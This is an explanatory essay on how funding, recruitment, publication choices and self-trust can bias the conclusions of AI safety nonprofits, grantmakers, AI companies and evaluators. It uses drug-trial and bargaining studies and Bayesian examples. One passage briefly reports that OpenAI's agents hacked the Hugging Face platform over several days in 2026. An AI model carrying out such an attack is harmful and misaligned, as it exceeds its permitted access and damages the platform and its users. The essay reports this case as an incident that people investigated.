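# Epistemic bias in AI safety organisations: funding, conclusions and trust in one's own reasoning

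## What the charge of bias is and which organisations it concerns

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Nonprofits, charitable funders and AI companies work in the field. They publish research, test AI models, advise governments and tell the public how serious they think the risks are. Much of the money and many of the people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers. Many of those people work hard to reason well, including by attaching probabilities to their beliefs and studying common human biases.

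They also tend to have a stake in the answers they give. A nonprofit that exists to warn of catastrophe would struggle to raise money after concluding that catastrophe was unlikely. A company that sells AI would struggle to carry on after concluding that nobody can build the stuff safely. So critics accuse these organisations of bias, and the accusation usually comes in two parts:

1. The organisation's conclusions fit its funding suspiciously well.
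2. When people raise doubts, the organisation points to its own good reasoning (or good character), which is the very thing in doubt.

Holden Karnofsky made a version of the bias charge against the Singularity Institute in 2012, a year before that research nonprofit renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, made one against the big grantmakers in 2025. Critics can make the charge against AI companies simply by pointing to revenue and share prices.

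The funding half of the charge can be that money makes people too alarmed about AI or that it makes them too calm. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). (Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit the firms that are supposed to obey them.) A year later *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the opposite charge, that safety groups hold back from criticising Anthropic because they fear losing future funding or jobs. Neither accuser is neutral. Albergotti called Sacks's accusation convenient for the White House's accelerationists, who want AI to develop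 faster, and the Center had just led a public statement against Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appealed to the company's own character on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. Critics were asking whether its commitment to safety would survive public shareholders. He said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit has been built into Anthropic's DNA", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That may be true, but it is the company's judgement of itself, so it offers little reassurance to somebody who doubts that the company's judgement will hold up.

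One milder case comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its head of AI safety grantmaking explained the hurry partly by shorter AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some stated level) and added that the people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct". Outsiders can check some of what those people predicted, but the person making this assessment is one of them.

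### Bias is neither lying nor being wrong

Sacks alleged a strategy, and therefore dishonesty. Albergotti replied that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That reasonably answers Sacks, but it doesn't answer a charge of bias, because biased people believe what they say. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, grants that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but still objects that the company benefits from framing safety as a problem. Four terms help to distinguish these charges.

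*Motivated reasoning* is seeking and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. For example, a man on a diet weighs 80 kg, but his unreliable bathroom scale shows 79 or 81 with equal chance. If it shows 79, he accepts the reading. If it shows 81, he suspects the scale, weighs himself once more and accepts the second reading. Three times out of four he ends up with 79, so his average result is 79.5 kg, half a kilo too light. He reads every number correctly, and checking a suspicious reading is good practice, but his results are biased because he checks only the readings he dislikes.

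The same scale shows the difference between bias and error. Suppose a woman who also weighs 80 kg steps on once each time she weighs herself and writes down whatever she sees. Her figure is always wrong by a kilo, but it is too high as often as too low, so she has no bias.

A *selection effect* is a slant in a group's views that comes from who joins, stays, gets funding or speaks, even if each member reasons honestly. If swimmers at an outdoor pool in January are asked whether cold water is pleasant, their honest answers won't show what most people would feel, because people who hate cold water stayed at home. Similarly, people who find the arguments for AI catastrophe silly mostly don't apply to work at MIRI, and people who think it reckless to build powerful AI mostly don't apply to companies that build it.

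A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a person or organisation gains or loses depending on the answer it gives. A mechanic who inspects a customer's brakes has one if he will earn money by replacing them. An outsider can establish this from the mechanic's situation, without knowing what he is thinking. But the brakes may really be worn, and a customer who dismisses his advice because of the conflict still doesn't know whether they are.

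*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill after several glasses of wine has reason to trust their sum less, even though the wine doesn't affect the correct total. Similarly, a safety group's funding is evidence about how much weight an outsider should give the group's estimate of whether AI will kill anybody, but not about whether it will. A reputation for careful thinking is also higher-order evidence, but it is a reason to trust the estimate more, which is why organisations suspected of bias appeal to it.

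### Four kinds of organisation, and who pays them

*Research nonprofits* produce arguments, data and forecasts, and they depend on donations. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and gave a median projection of $8 million for 2026. The fundraising appeal containing these figures also quotes the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. A warning of extinction next to a request for money looks bad, but it is hard to see how a group that believed the warning could ask for money in any other way.

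MIRI's recent history also fits awkwardly with the simplest version of the charge, in which the conclusions follow the donors. Until about 2022 its main work was technical research. When it turned to public warning it admitted that it didn't know how many past funders would come along. The December 2025 fundraiser fell well short of its $6 million target, at $3.4 million including a matching grant. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The message came before that money did. (Whether the money will now make the message harder to change is another matter.)

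Not every research nonprofit focuses on issuing warnings. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, presents itself as a neutral source of data. According to its *Support us*, it received $22.7 million from a single general-support grant in October 2026.

*Grantmakers* decide where rich people's money goes. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its biggest funder is Moskovitz, who gives with his wife Cari Tuna, mostly through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that other donors supply a growing share. These sums are hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of the field. Moskovitz and Tuna did invest in Anthropic, however. Forbes India's *Change agents*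 put their stake at an estimated $500 million and reported that they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct tie. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and planned to give away at least $1 billion that year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Part of that giving goes to reducing the risks of AI, while the foundation's wealth depends on the value of a company that creates those risks.

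*AI companies* sell the use of their models. Anthropic's customers pay mainly by how much they use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so holding back a model costs the company sales. Anthropic reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $7.7 million an hour, more than MIRI spent in the whole of 2025. Anthropic also raised more than $107 billion from investors through its November listing and a private placement, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

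*Independent evaluators* are bodies outside the AI companies that test their models or review their safety claims. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts a good deal of free model use from the companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described the organisation as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, and gave that free use as an example.

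Access can matter more than money to an evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. It has also waived any right to block what they publish, except in a few narrow categories. The arrangement is generous, but Anthropic can presumably end it, since it granted the access voluntarily.

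Evaluators' budgets have grown fast. Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years. Redwood is a technical lab whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It is still unsettled who should pay for such work in the long run. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

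| Kind of organisation | Who pays | The answer it gains by |
|---|---|---|
| Research nonprofit that warns (MIRI) | Donors | The risk is high |
| Grantmaker (Coefficient Giving) | Wealthy donors | Whatever its donors and peers respect |
| AI company (Anthropic) | Customers and investors | The risk is real but manageable |
| Independent evaluator (METR) | Donors, with free model use from companies | Whatever keeps the companies' doors open |

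The table lists temptations but doesn't show that anyone gives in to them. It also simplifies the incentives. An AI company that doesn't advertise its caution would gain more from plain reassurance than from calling the risks "real but manageable". An evaluator needs the companies' goodwill, but it also needs the models to be worth worrying about, because nobody would pay for evaluations of harmless models.

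The rows are also connected to each other. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood and Epoch, and it is the primary funder of Transformer, a news outlet that covers all of these organisations and discloses this funding. The seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated those pledges at $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion, and the November listing valued it at about four times as much. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach safety groups. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the share prices of the companies under scrutiny. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and another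 major safety donor, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, already depends on AI. If that is right, a safety group can be funded by people who fear AI and also get richer as it succeeds.

### Why slow feedback makes it worse

Many trades function despite conflicts of interest. A mechanic who invents faults will eventually meet a customer who asks for a second opinion, and a weather forecaster who likes to predict sunshine will be proved wrong when it rains. Where the same kind of question recurs and the answer arrives quickly, biased people discover their bias or lose their audience.

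The central claims of AI safety concern an event that hasn't happened. MIRI's prediction is about superintelligence, which does not exist. If somebody builds it and the prediction is true, nobody will be alive to confirm it. If everyone is fine in 2040, MIRI can reply that nobody built it or that the warnings worked, and either reply might be correct. When a company's new model causes no catastrophe, that fits equally well with the safeguards being good and with the model still being too weak for them to matter. A grantmaker can count the researchers it has funded, but it can't measure whether the chance of extinction has fallen from, say, 10 percent to 9.

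Some related claims do get tested, such as forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents could carry out a coordinated hack over several days, but it did not show what a far more capable system would do. An alarmed observer can treat the attack as a small preview of the disaster they fear, and a calmer one can treat it as an incident that people caught and investigated. Both still have to argue from what happened in 2026 to the future they expect.

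Small biases can compound over a long argument. Suppose that disaster requires five things to happen, and that a fair estimate gives each one a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it. The chance of disaster is then about 17 percent. Someone who leans towards alarm and puts each step at 77 percent arrives at 27 percent, while someone who leans towards reassurance and puts each at 63 percent arrives at 10 percent. Each of their estimates would look reasonable to a reviewer, yet one person thinks disaster nearly three times as likely as the other does. They could disagree for years, whereas a weather forecaster with a bias that size would be found out within a few months.

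## How funding and recruitment can shape conclusions without dishonesty

An organisation's view of AI risk results from many smaller decisions. People choose which questions to study, what numbers to put on the unknowns and which findings to announce. Managers decide whom to hire, and funders decide whether to pay for more of the work. The five-step estimate that came out at 10, 17 or 27 percent involved only the choice of numbers. The other decisions can also tilt a conclusion, even when everyone involved tells the truth.

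### Choosing the question

Funding narrows many open questions to the few that get studied. Even if every study is accurate, the public can still get a lopsided picture.

Tobacco companies paid for research into the genetic causes of cancer. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) gives this as a case of an industry supporting convenient research without corrupting any scientist. Genes do affect who gets cancer, but someone who reads ten newspaper stories about genes for every one about cigarettes will probably worry less about cigarettes. Drug trials allow subtler versions of this, such as comparing a new drug with an unsuitable rival or with the wrong dose of a good one. If a trial finds that a new painkiller beats half an aspirin, the result is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the drug beats a full dose, which is what patients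 need to know.

A nonprofit worried that people will lose control of AI has reason to ask how a system might escape from its developers, and an AI company has reason to ask whether its new safeguards block more harmful requests than its old ones. Both are good questions, but no answer to either would show that the organisation should shut down.

Organisations sometimes assess whether their own work is worth the money, but mostly in private. In 2021 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, published an essay on motivated reasoning in the movement. He observed that its organisations rarely if ever concluded from an internal evaluation that their work wasn't worth doing, and that people with no connection to them had published few if any careful evaluations of them. He had not read the internal evaluations closely, and he admitted that unusually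 good organisations would produce the same pattern. The evidence on this point about AI safety groups is therefore little more than an insider's impression.

### Setting the numbers

Once an analyst has a question, they have to estimate figures from patchy evidence. The evidence is usually consistent with a range of values for each unknown, and the analyst must pick one.

The 2021 essay quotes a consultant who worked for a medical device startup in the 1990s. The company paid him well, took him out to dinner and sent him to nice places, but it never pressured him and had no right to review his publications. He wrote a cost-effectiveness analysis of the device and thought he was being objective. When he reread it about ten years later, he found that he had shaded nearly every choice slightly in the device's favour. The reviewers hadn't noticed because each choice was reasonable on its own.

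Slight shading matters a lot when an analysis multiplies its figures together. Suppose the value of the device depends on ten factors, such as how many people have the disease, what share of them doctors would treat and what share of those would benefit. If the consultant raises each factor by 10 percent, the result is too high by a factor of

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

A device that returns 50 cents of benefit per dollar now appears to return $1.30, so a bad purchase looks like a good one. If he had instead made careless errors of the same size, five upwards and five downwards, they would have nearly cancelled out (1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.95). If he had added ten items instead of multiplying them, raising each by 10 percent would have raised the total by only 10 percent.

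The five-step estimate of disaster multiplied its figures in the same way, as do many estimates of a grant's benefits. If two analysts each make a ten-step estimate, and one leans 10 percent high at every step while the other leans 10 percent low, their results will differ more than sevenfold.

The consultant is one anonymous person describing his own behaviour from memory. He also can't know what he would have written for a neutral client. Experimenters can avoid the second problem by randomly assigning people to sides and giving both sides the same evidence.

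*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment with 98 business students, who worked in pairs. One student in each pair played a motorcycle accident victim suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages about the case, then guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had half an hour to agree on a payment, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's decision would settle the case.

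The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who simply read the file and bargained, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', even though both sides had the same evidence and a reason to get the answer right. Nobody had chosen their side, so recruitment can't explain the gap. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively, and also reports evidence of it from real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

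In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap fell to $4,676, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent.

Simply telling people about the bias had no effect on it in earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues report. The students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Similarly, in Spamann's *Extension* (2020), law students favoured a randomly assigned side within 40 minutes, and reminding them that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy didn't reduce the effect. This is a problem for a community that hopes to protect itself by reading about biases.

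These were students in short exercises. A safety researcher may spend months on an estimate and have colleagues who criticise it, which could reduce the bias or could give the researcher more time to find good arguments for the preferred figure. A closer comparison is with psychologists who assess how dangerous criminal defendants are, since they are trained experts putting numbers on a danger, like many people in AI safety. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law article about settling lawsuits, reports that psychologists given the same facts gave higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution had hired them than when they believed the defence had.

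### Who joins

Recruitment can bias a group's average opinion even when everyone in it reports their views honestly. Suppose the right estimate of some AI risk, given everything known today, is 10 percent, and a thousand thoughtful people estimate it independently. Their answers form a bell curve centred on 10 percent, so the group as a whole has no bias. The standard deviation is 4 percentage points, which puts about two-thirds of the answers between 6 and 14 percent.

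Now suppose that only the people above 14 percent care enough to take a job at a nonprofit that warns about this risk. They are more than one standard deviation above the mean, and there are about 159 of them. Their average must be higher than 14, since that is the lowest answer among them. To find it, a statistician divides the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off by the share of people beyond the cut-off:

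0.242 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

The staff therefore average about 16 percent. They reasoned as well as the people who stayed away, but their errors happened to make the job more attractive.

The staff will also agree with one another to a misleading degree. The standard deviation is only about 1.8 points among the recruits, compared with 4 among the original thousand. A visitor who met dozens of independent-minded people who had all reached similar answers might reasonably be impressed. Asking one of them to check another's work wouldn't reveal much, because both were selected in the same way.

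An AI company can have the same problem in reverse. If only the most worried sixth of the thousand refuse to work there, its staff will average about 9 percent. That is nearly right, but only because most people in this example are willing to work there. If the company attracted only the least worried sixth, its staff would average about 4 percent.

The calculation assumes that people's estimates differ by chance, but some people know more than others. If the people who have studied AI longest are also the most worried, a nonprofit that hires worried people is partly hiring knowledgeable ones, and its higher average may be closer to the truth. A company could make the same argument about engineers who work with its models every day and feel calm. The calculation can't settle whether the nonprofit or the company is right, but it does show that a consensus among staff is weaker evidence than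 it looks.

The 2021 essay takes its example of this from the author's friend, a cryptocurrency trader. Most cryptocurrency startups made sense only if bitcoin would rise more than fivefold, so the people who worked at them naturally expected it to rise. The essay also warns against reading too much into a group's make-up. If every leader in effective altruism had the same star sign, that would be odd, but it would be weak evidence about their views on charity.

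Employers can also filter applicants by their views. One reader of the essay described how someone might judge a newcomer naive for not being confused enough about an important question, then notice that everyone who wasn't naive seemed confused about it. A hiring manager could likewise judge applicants naive for not being worried enough about AI, while feeling that they were testing for good judgement.

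In practice it is hard to tell the effects of recruitment apart from motivated reasoning. Practising litigators tend to be too confident in their clients' cases, but this may be partly because they choose their field, firm and clients. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying practice court competitions at three American law schools that assigned students to sides at random. The students still judged that the evidence and the moral arguments strongly favoured their own side. Being an advocate can therefore produce the bias without selection, though selection may add to it among practising lawyers.

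The two problems need different remedies. Listing weaknesses may help an analyst who is shading figures, but it can't bring in the views of people who never applied.

### Who gets funded again

Each person is recruited once but funded repeatedly, so a small preference among funders can build up. Holman and Bruner explain how in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), which begins with a medical disaster.

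Many heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat. In 1979 Bernard Lown, a professor at Harvard, proposed that suppressing irregular beats might prevent the attacks. He also warned that available drugs could threaten patients' survival. The Harvard team tested drugs by counting deaths. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more hopeful. They measured whether a drug suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks, whereas counting deaths took years and cost far more.

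Drug companies liked the quick method and hired the people who used it. They held a conference on how the American drug regulator should judge these medicines and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle later noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still favoured the quick method kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels.

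Eventually a large randomised trial counted deaths and found that the drugs increased them. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, so he could truthfully say that the money hadn't changed his mind. Several researchers with industry funding even helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner call the process *industrial selection*. A sponsor finds people who already use a method that suits it and makes them more productive, and the profession then rewards that productivity.

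They also built a computer model in which money cannot corrupt anyone. It works like this:

1. Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Withholding the drug succeeds 50 percent of the time and giving it succeeds 45 percent of the time, but they don't know this.
2. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they currently think is better. They share results with the colleagues they are connected to and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
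3. Each researcher measures success in a slightly different way, so the drug looks better by some methods than by others.
4. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points. The money pays for extra trials in every round.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes over the method of someone already there. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to learn from them.

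Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials a round, and four of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. If newcomers are more likely to learn from researchers in proportion to the trials they run, a newcomer has a 20 percent chance of learning from one of those four. If the company pays for 100 extra trials for each of the four, they run 700 of the 1,900 trials, and the chance rises to about 37 percent. After a few newcomers have joined, the method is more common and the company has more people to fund.

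In the simulations, even modest funding made the researchers much less likely to settle on the better treatment. This occurred only when the researchers' methods varied, since a company can't pick out a favourable method if everybody uses the same one.

Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because the company's money had helped make them productive. The public funder helped only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for. In the real case, too, many of the company-funded heart researchers held government grants.

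Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that the company in the model knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform, which in reality even the researcher doesn't know. In their own version, the company has to learn from results as they come in, but could still push the researchers away from the truth. A second funder that gave out money at random seemed to counteract the bias. They also ask how a public funder could tell which work a company had paid for, given how badly researchers disclose such ties.

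Both models show that the process can happen, but not how often it does. A sponsor can start it without being greedy. A donor who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous will tend to think the best work comes from people whose methods reveal dangers. Those people can then take on more junior researchers, who will learn the same methods. An AI company that pays for safety research could, just as sincerely, favour methods that reveal fixable problems. If the next funder looks only at publications and reputation, it will reward the researchers the first funder picked.

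### Who speaks and what gets published

Outsiders hear only some of an organisation's findings. Suppose, to take another example from the 2021 essay, that a hundred clever people have each made an honest guess about the value of cryptocurrency. The average of all hundred guesses might be quite accurate. But enthusiasts start newsletters and go on podcasts, while people who find the subject mildly disappointing rarely discuss it in public. If the public hears only the ten most optimistic guesses, their average will be about 1.75 standard deviations too high, even though none of the ten people has exaggerated.

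Findings, like people, can be missing from the debate. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy disputed the essay's claim that internal evaluations almost never come out badly. He said that whenever he investigated a proposed project on AI, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly supported background research and training. This is some evidence that Open Philanthropy was honest with itself, but it also means that there were unflattering results that outsiders mostly couldn't see. The essay's author agreed with another reader that publishing some of these analyses would probably improve public debate, though he accepted that it might cost too much or reveal sensitive information.

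Publishing an estimate also exposes an organisation to criticism it could have avoided by keeping the estimate private. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity that plans for global food shortages, published an estimate of its own cost-effectiveness. An outside reviewer's figures were noticeably lower, and the essay used the case as possible evidence of motivated reasoning. The reviewer objected that the charity was unusually transparent rather than unusually bad, and still thought its impact was pretty large.

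### What medical researchers have measured

Medicine offers the best evidence on the combined size of these effects. Researchers usually disclose who paid for a clinical trial, and trials within one field are often similar enough to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes hundreds of studies that compare trial results by sponsor.

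The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 other trials favoured a product, 63 or 64 of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), although the reviewers rated the evidence for that figure as low quality.

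The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most of the usual quality checks, and more of them properly concealed who was getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias must come from something the standard checks don't cover. Written conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored trials (0.83 times as often as in others), so some of the slant arises when people describe what they found.

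Unlike the bargaining experiments, these comparisons did not randomly assign sponsors to drugs. A company that expects a drug to fail has good reason not to pay for a trial of it, so some of the difference could reflect sensible choices about what to test.

A more recent comparison, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, has the same limitation. It covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

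The gaps can be much larger in review articles, whose writers decide which studies to include and what they mean. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking in 1998. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of them, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. When Barnes and Bero took account of the quality of the articles, their topics, their dates and whether they had gone through peer review, industry ties were the only thing that predicted the conclusion. (The tobacco industry also deceived people deliberately, so it would be generous to put the whole gap down to honest bias.)

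*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found a similar pattern in a tiny sample of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener makers reached favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor. The sponsored reviews were no more likely to fail a standard check for bias, mainly because most of the others failed it too.

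No study appears to have compared how often AI safety nonprofits and independent groups conclude that AI is dangerous. Medical researchers can compare sponsored trials with publicly funded ones, but independent groups would be hard to find in AI safety because most people who study AI catastrophe for a living depend on a handful of donors or on the AI companies.

Other parts of the medical comparison do apply to AI safety. Safety researchers choose questions, estimate uncertain numbers and describe their results, often with more freedom than someone running a drug trial under a fixed plan. An essay on the chance of human extinction resembles a review article much more than a trial, so the very large differences among reviews may be the more relevant warning. In both fields, a funder's money also helps people build careers and train successors.

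But a drug company gains directly when its product looks good, whereas a donor who fears AI would presumably welcome learning that it was safe, though staff who would lose their jobs might have mixed feelings. Researchers could also eventually settle the question about the heart drugs by counting deaths and publishing the result in time to save other patients, but no such trial is available for superintelligence.

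### Looking for a slant in the errors

An outsider who can't compare hundreds of trials can still examine one organisation's mistakes. Everybody makes mistakes, so finding some proves little. The 2021 essay suggests looking for two patterns. If motivated reasoning is common, an organisation's errors should mostly favour the conclusion it wants, and a deeper analysis should usually make its work look less valuable than the first estimate did.

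In 2015, Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, estimated its own impact using two assumptions that made it look better. It assumed that 5 percent of members would drop out each year, which later looked too optimistic. It also discounted future donations by 3.5 percent a year, while other groups in effective altruism were using roughly 10 to 20 percent. A donation ten years away is worth nearly twice as much at 3.5 percent as at 10 percent.

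Something similar happened at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. An Open Philanthropy analyst questioned some of the people whose careers it claimed to have changed, and several credited it with a significantly smaller role than it had claimed.

This evidence is thin, as the author said. He hadn't collected a representative sample or read all of the assessments carefully. He claimed only that the examples were what one would expect if bias were common, which is weaker than claiming that it was. He found very few published estimates in the part of effective altruism that includes AI safety, and his main example there was the charity that plans for food shortages.

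One reader offered the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, as a counterexample. It tested its own teaching in a randomised trial, with disappointing results, and dropped large parts of its early curriculum, though the reader doubted that the trial was the main reason.

The two patterns can also mislead. Suppose a hundred charities are equally good, and honest analysts estimate the value of each with some random error. The five highest estimates attract attention, so other people check them. Because those estimates are high partly by luck, the checks will usually lower them even though nobody was biased. A fair test would recheck a random sample of all the estimates and use a referee who looks for errors in both directions, because a hostile critic will mostly find overestimates.

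With those precautions, the same test would work on either side of the argument about AI. It would count against a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe if its errors mostly exaggerated the danger, and against a company if its errors mostly exaggerated the strength of the safeguards.

A year later the author criticised his own essay. He said he had written about effective altruists as if they were all alike, when a small core of people made most of the important decisions, and he had examined few of those decisions. He had also looked only at things people did, though the movement's bigger failures might be things it never tried. He knew of no useful result from the essay and thought it probably hadn't been worth the time it took to write or read. One reader thought this was too harsh, because eleven other posts on the forum had cited the essay and people don't usually tell an author when an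 essay has made them reason a little more carefully.

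## How a group can go wrong in updating on its own good reasoning

A group can come to trust its own reasoning without anyone checking its answers, even if it handles probabilities with great care. People who estimate the risks of AI often defend their figures by pointing out how carefully they think. That defence is sometimes fair, since a safety group whose forecasts have come true has earned trust, just as a weather forecaster who has been right about nine of the last ten days deserves to be believed by neighbours who can't follow her reasoning.

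### What a colleague's word is worth

Suppose a safety group thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a company's new safeguard will fail within a year. Call this claim H. A colleague joins the discussion, and the group thinks he is equally likely to be a good judge, who gets questions like this right 90 percent of the time, or a coin-flipper, who gets them right half the time. He says H is true.

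On average the group expects him to be right 70 percent of the time, halfway between 90 and 50, so r = 0.7. Call the group's starting belief in H p, which is also 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives a new belief of

rp ÷ [rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)] = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 84.5 percent.

The top of the fraction is the chance that H is true and he says so. The bottom adds the chance that H is false and he says it's true anyway.

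His remark should also improve the group's opinion of him a little, because good judges say likely things more often than coin-flippers do. The chance that he is a good judge rises from 50 percent to

0.5 × [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] ÷ 0.58 = 0.33 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 57 percent.

Both formulas are simple cases of a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) tests that model in simulations.

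Now suppose that before he spoke, the group had looked up ten of his old predictions and found that nine came true. A correct prediction is 1.8 times as probable from a good judge as from a coin-flipper (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and a wrong one is 0.2 times as probable (0.1 ÷ 0.5). These figures are *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them together gives

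1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40,

so the odds that he is a good judge go from even to about 40 to 1, or 97.5 percent. If this man asserts H, the group should move from 70 percent to 95. It would be silly to refuse, and a group that has a record like his is entitled to mention it.

Von Sydow and colleagues call this way of judging a source *outcome-based*. Their example is a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can learn by comparing its results with what eventually happens. They admit that even this relies on some belief, since people see only a belly or later a baby, not the pregnancy itself. Still, a baby is much better evidence than the test maker's opinion.

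### Marking one's own exam

Suppose instead that the colleague has no record and denies H. The group should drop from 70 percent to 50. It will also think less of him, because the chance that he is a good judge falls to

0.5 × [0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)] ÷ 0.42 = 0.17 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 40 percent.

This happens even if H is false and he is right. The group can't yet see whether H is true, so it can only compare his view with its own.

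The arithmetic is correct, and everyone does something similar. As von Sydow and colleagues point out, most people will trust a stranger less if the stranger says that the Earth is flat, which is sensible because their own belief about the Earth is well supported. The method goes wrong when it is unclear whether the group's own beliefs are well supported. If the evidence justified giving H a probability of only 30 percent, then trust in the colleague who asserted H should have fallen to 40 percent, and trust in the one who denied it should have risen to 57 percent.

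Small changes like these add up. Suppose the group holds ten unrelated beliefs, each at 70 percent, and the colleague shares all of them. Each agreement multiplies the odds that he is a good judge by 0.66 ÷ 0.5 = 1.32, and 1.32¹⁰ is about 16. The group is now 94 percent sure that he is a good judge, nearly as sure as it was after checking ten predictions, even though this time it has checked nothing. If the group's beliefs were really no better than guesses, a good judge would have shared only about five of them, so a colleague who shares all ten has probably been relying on the same sources as the group.

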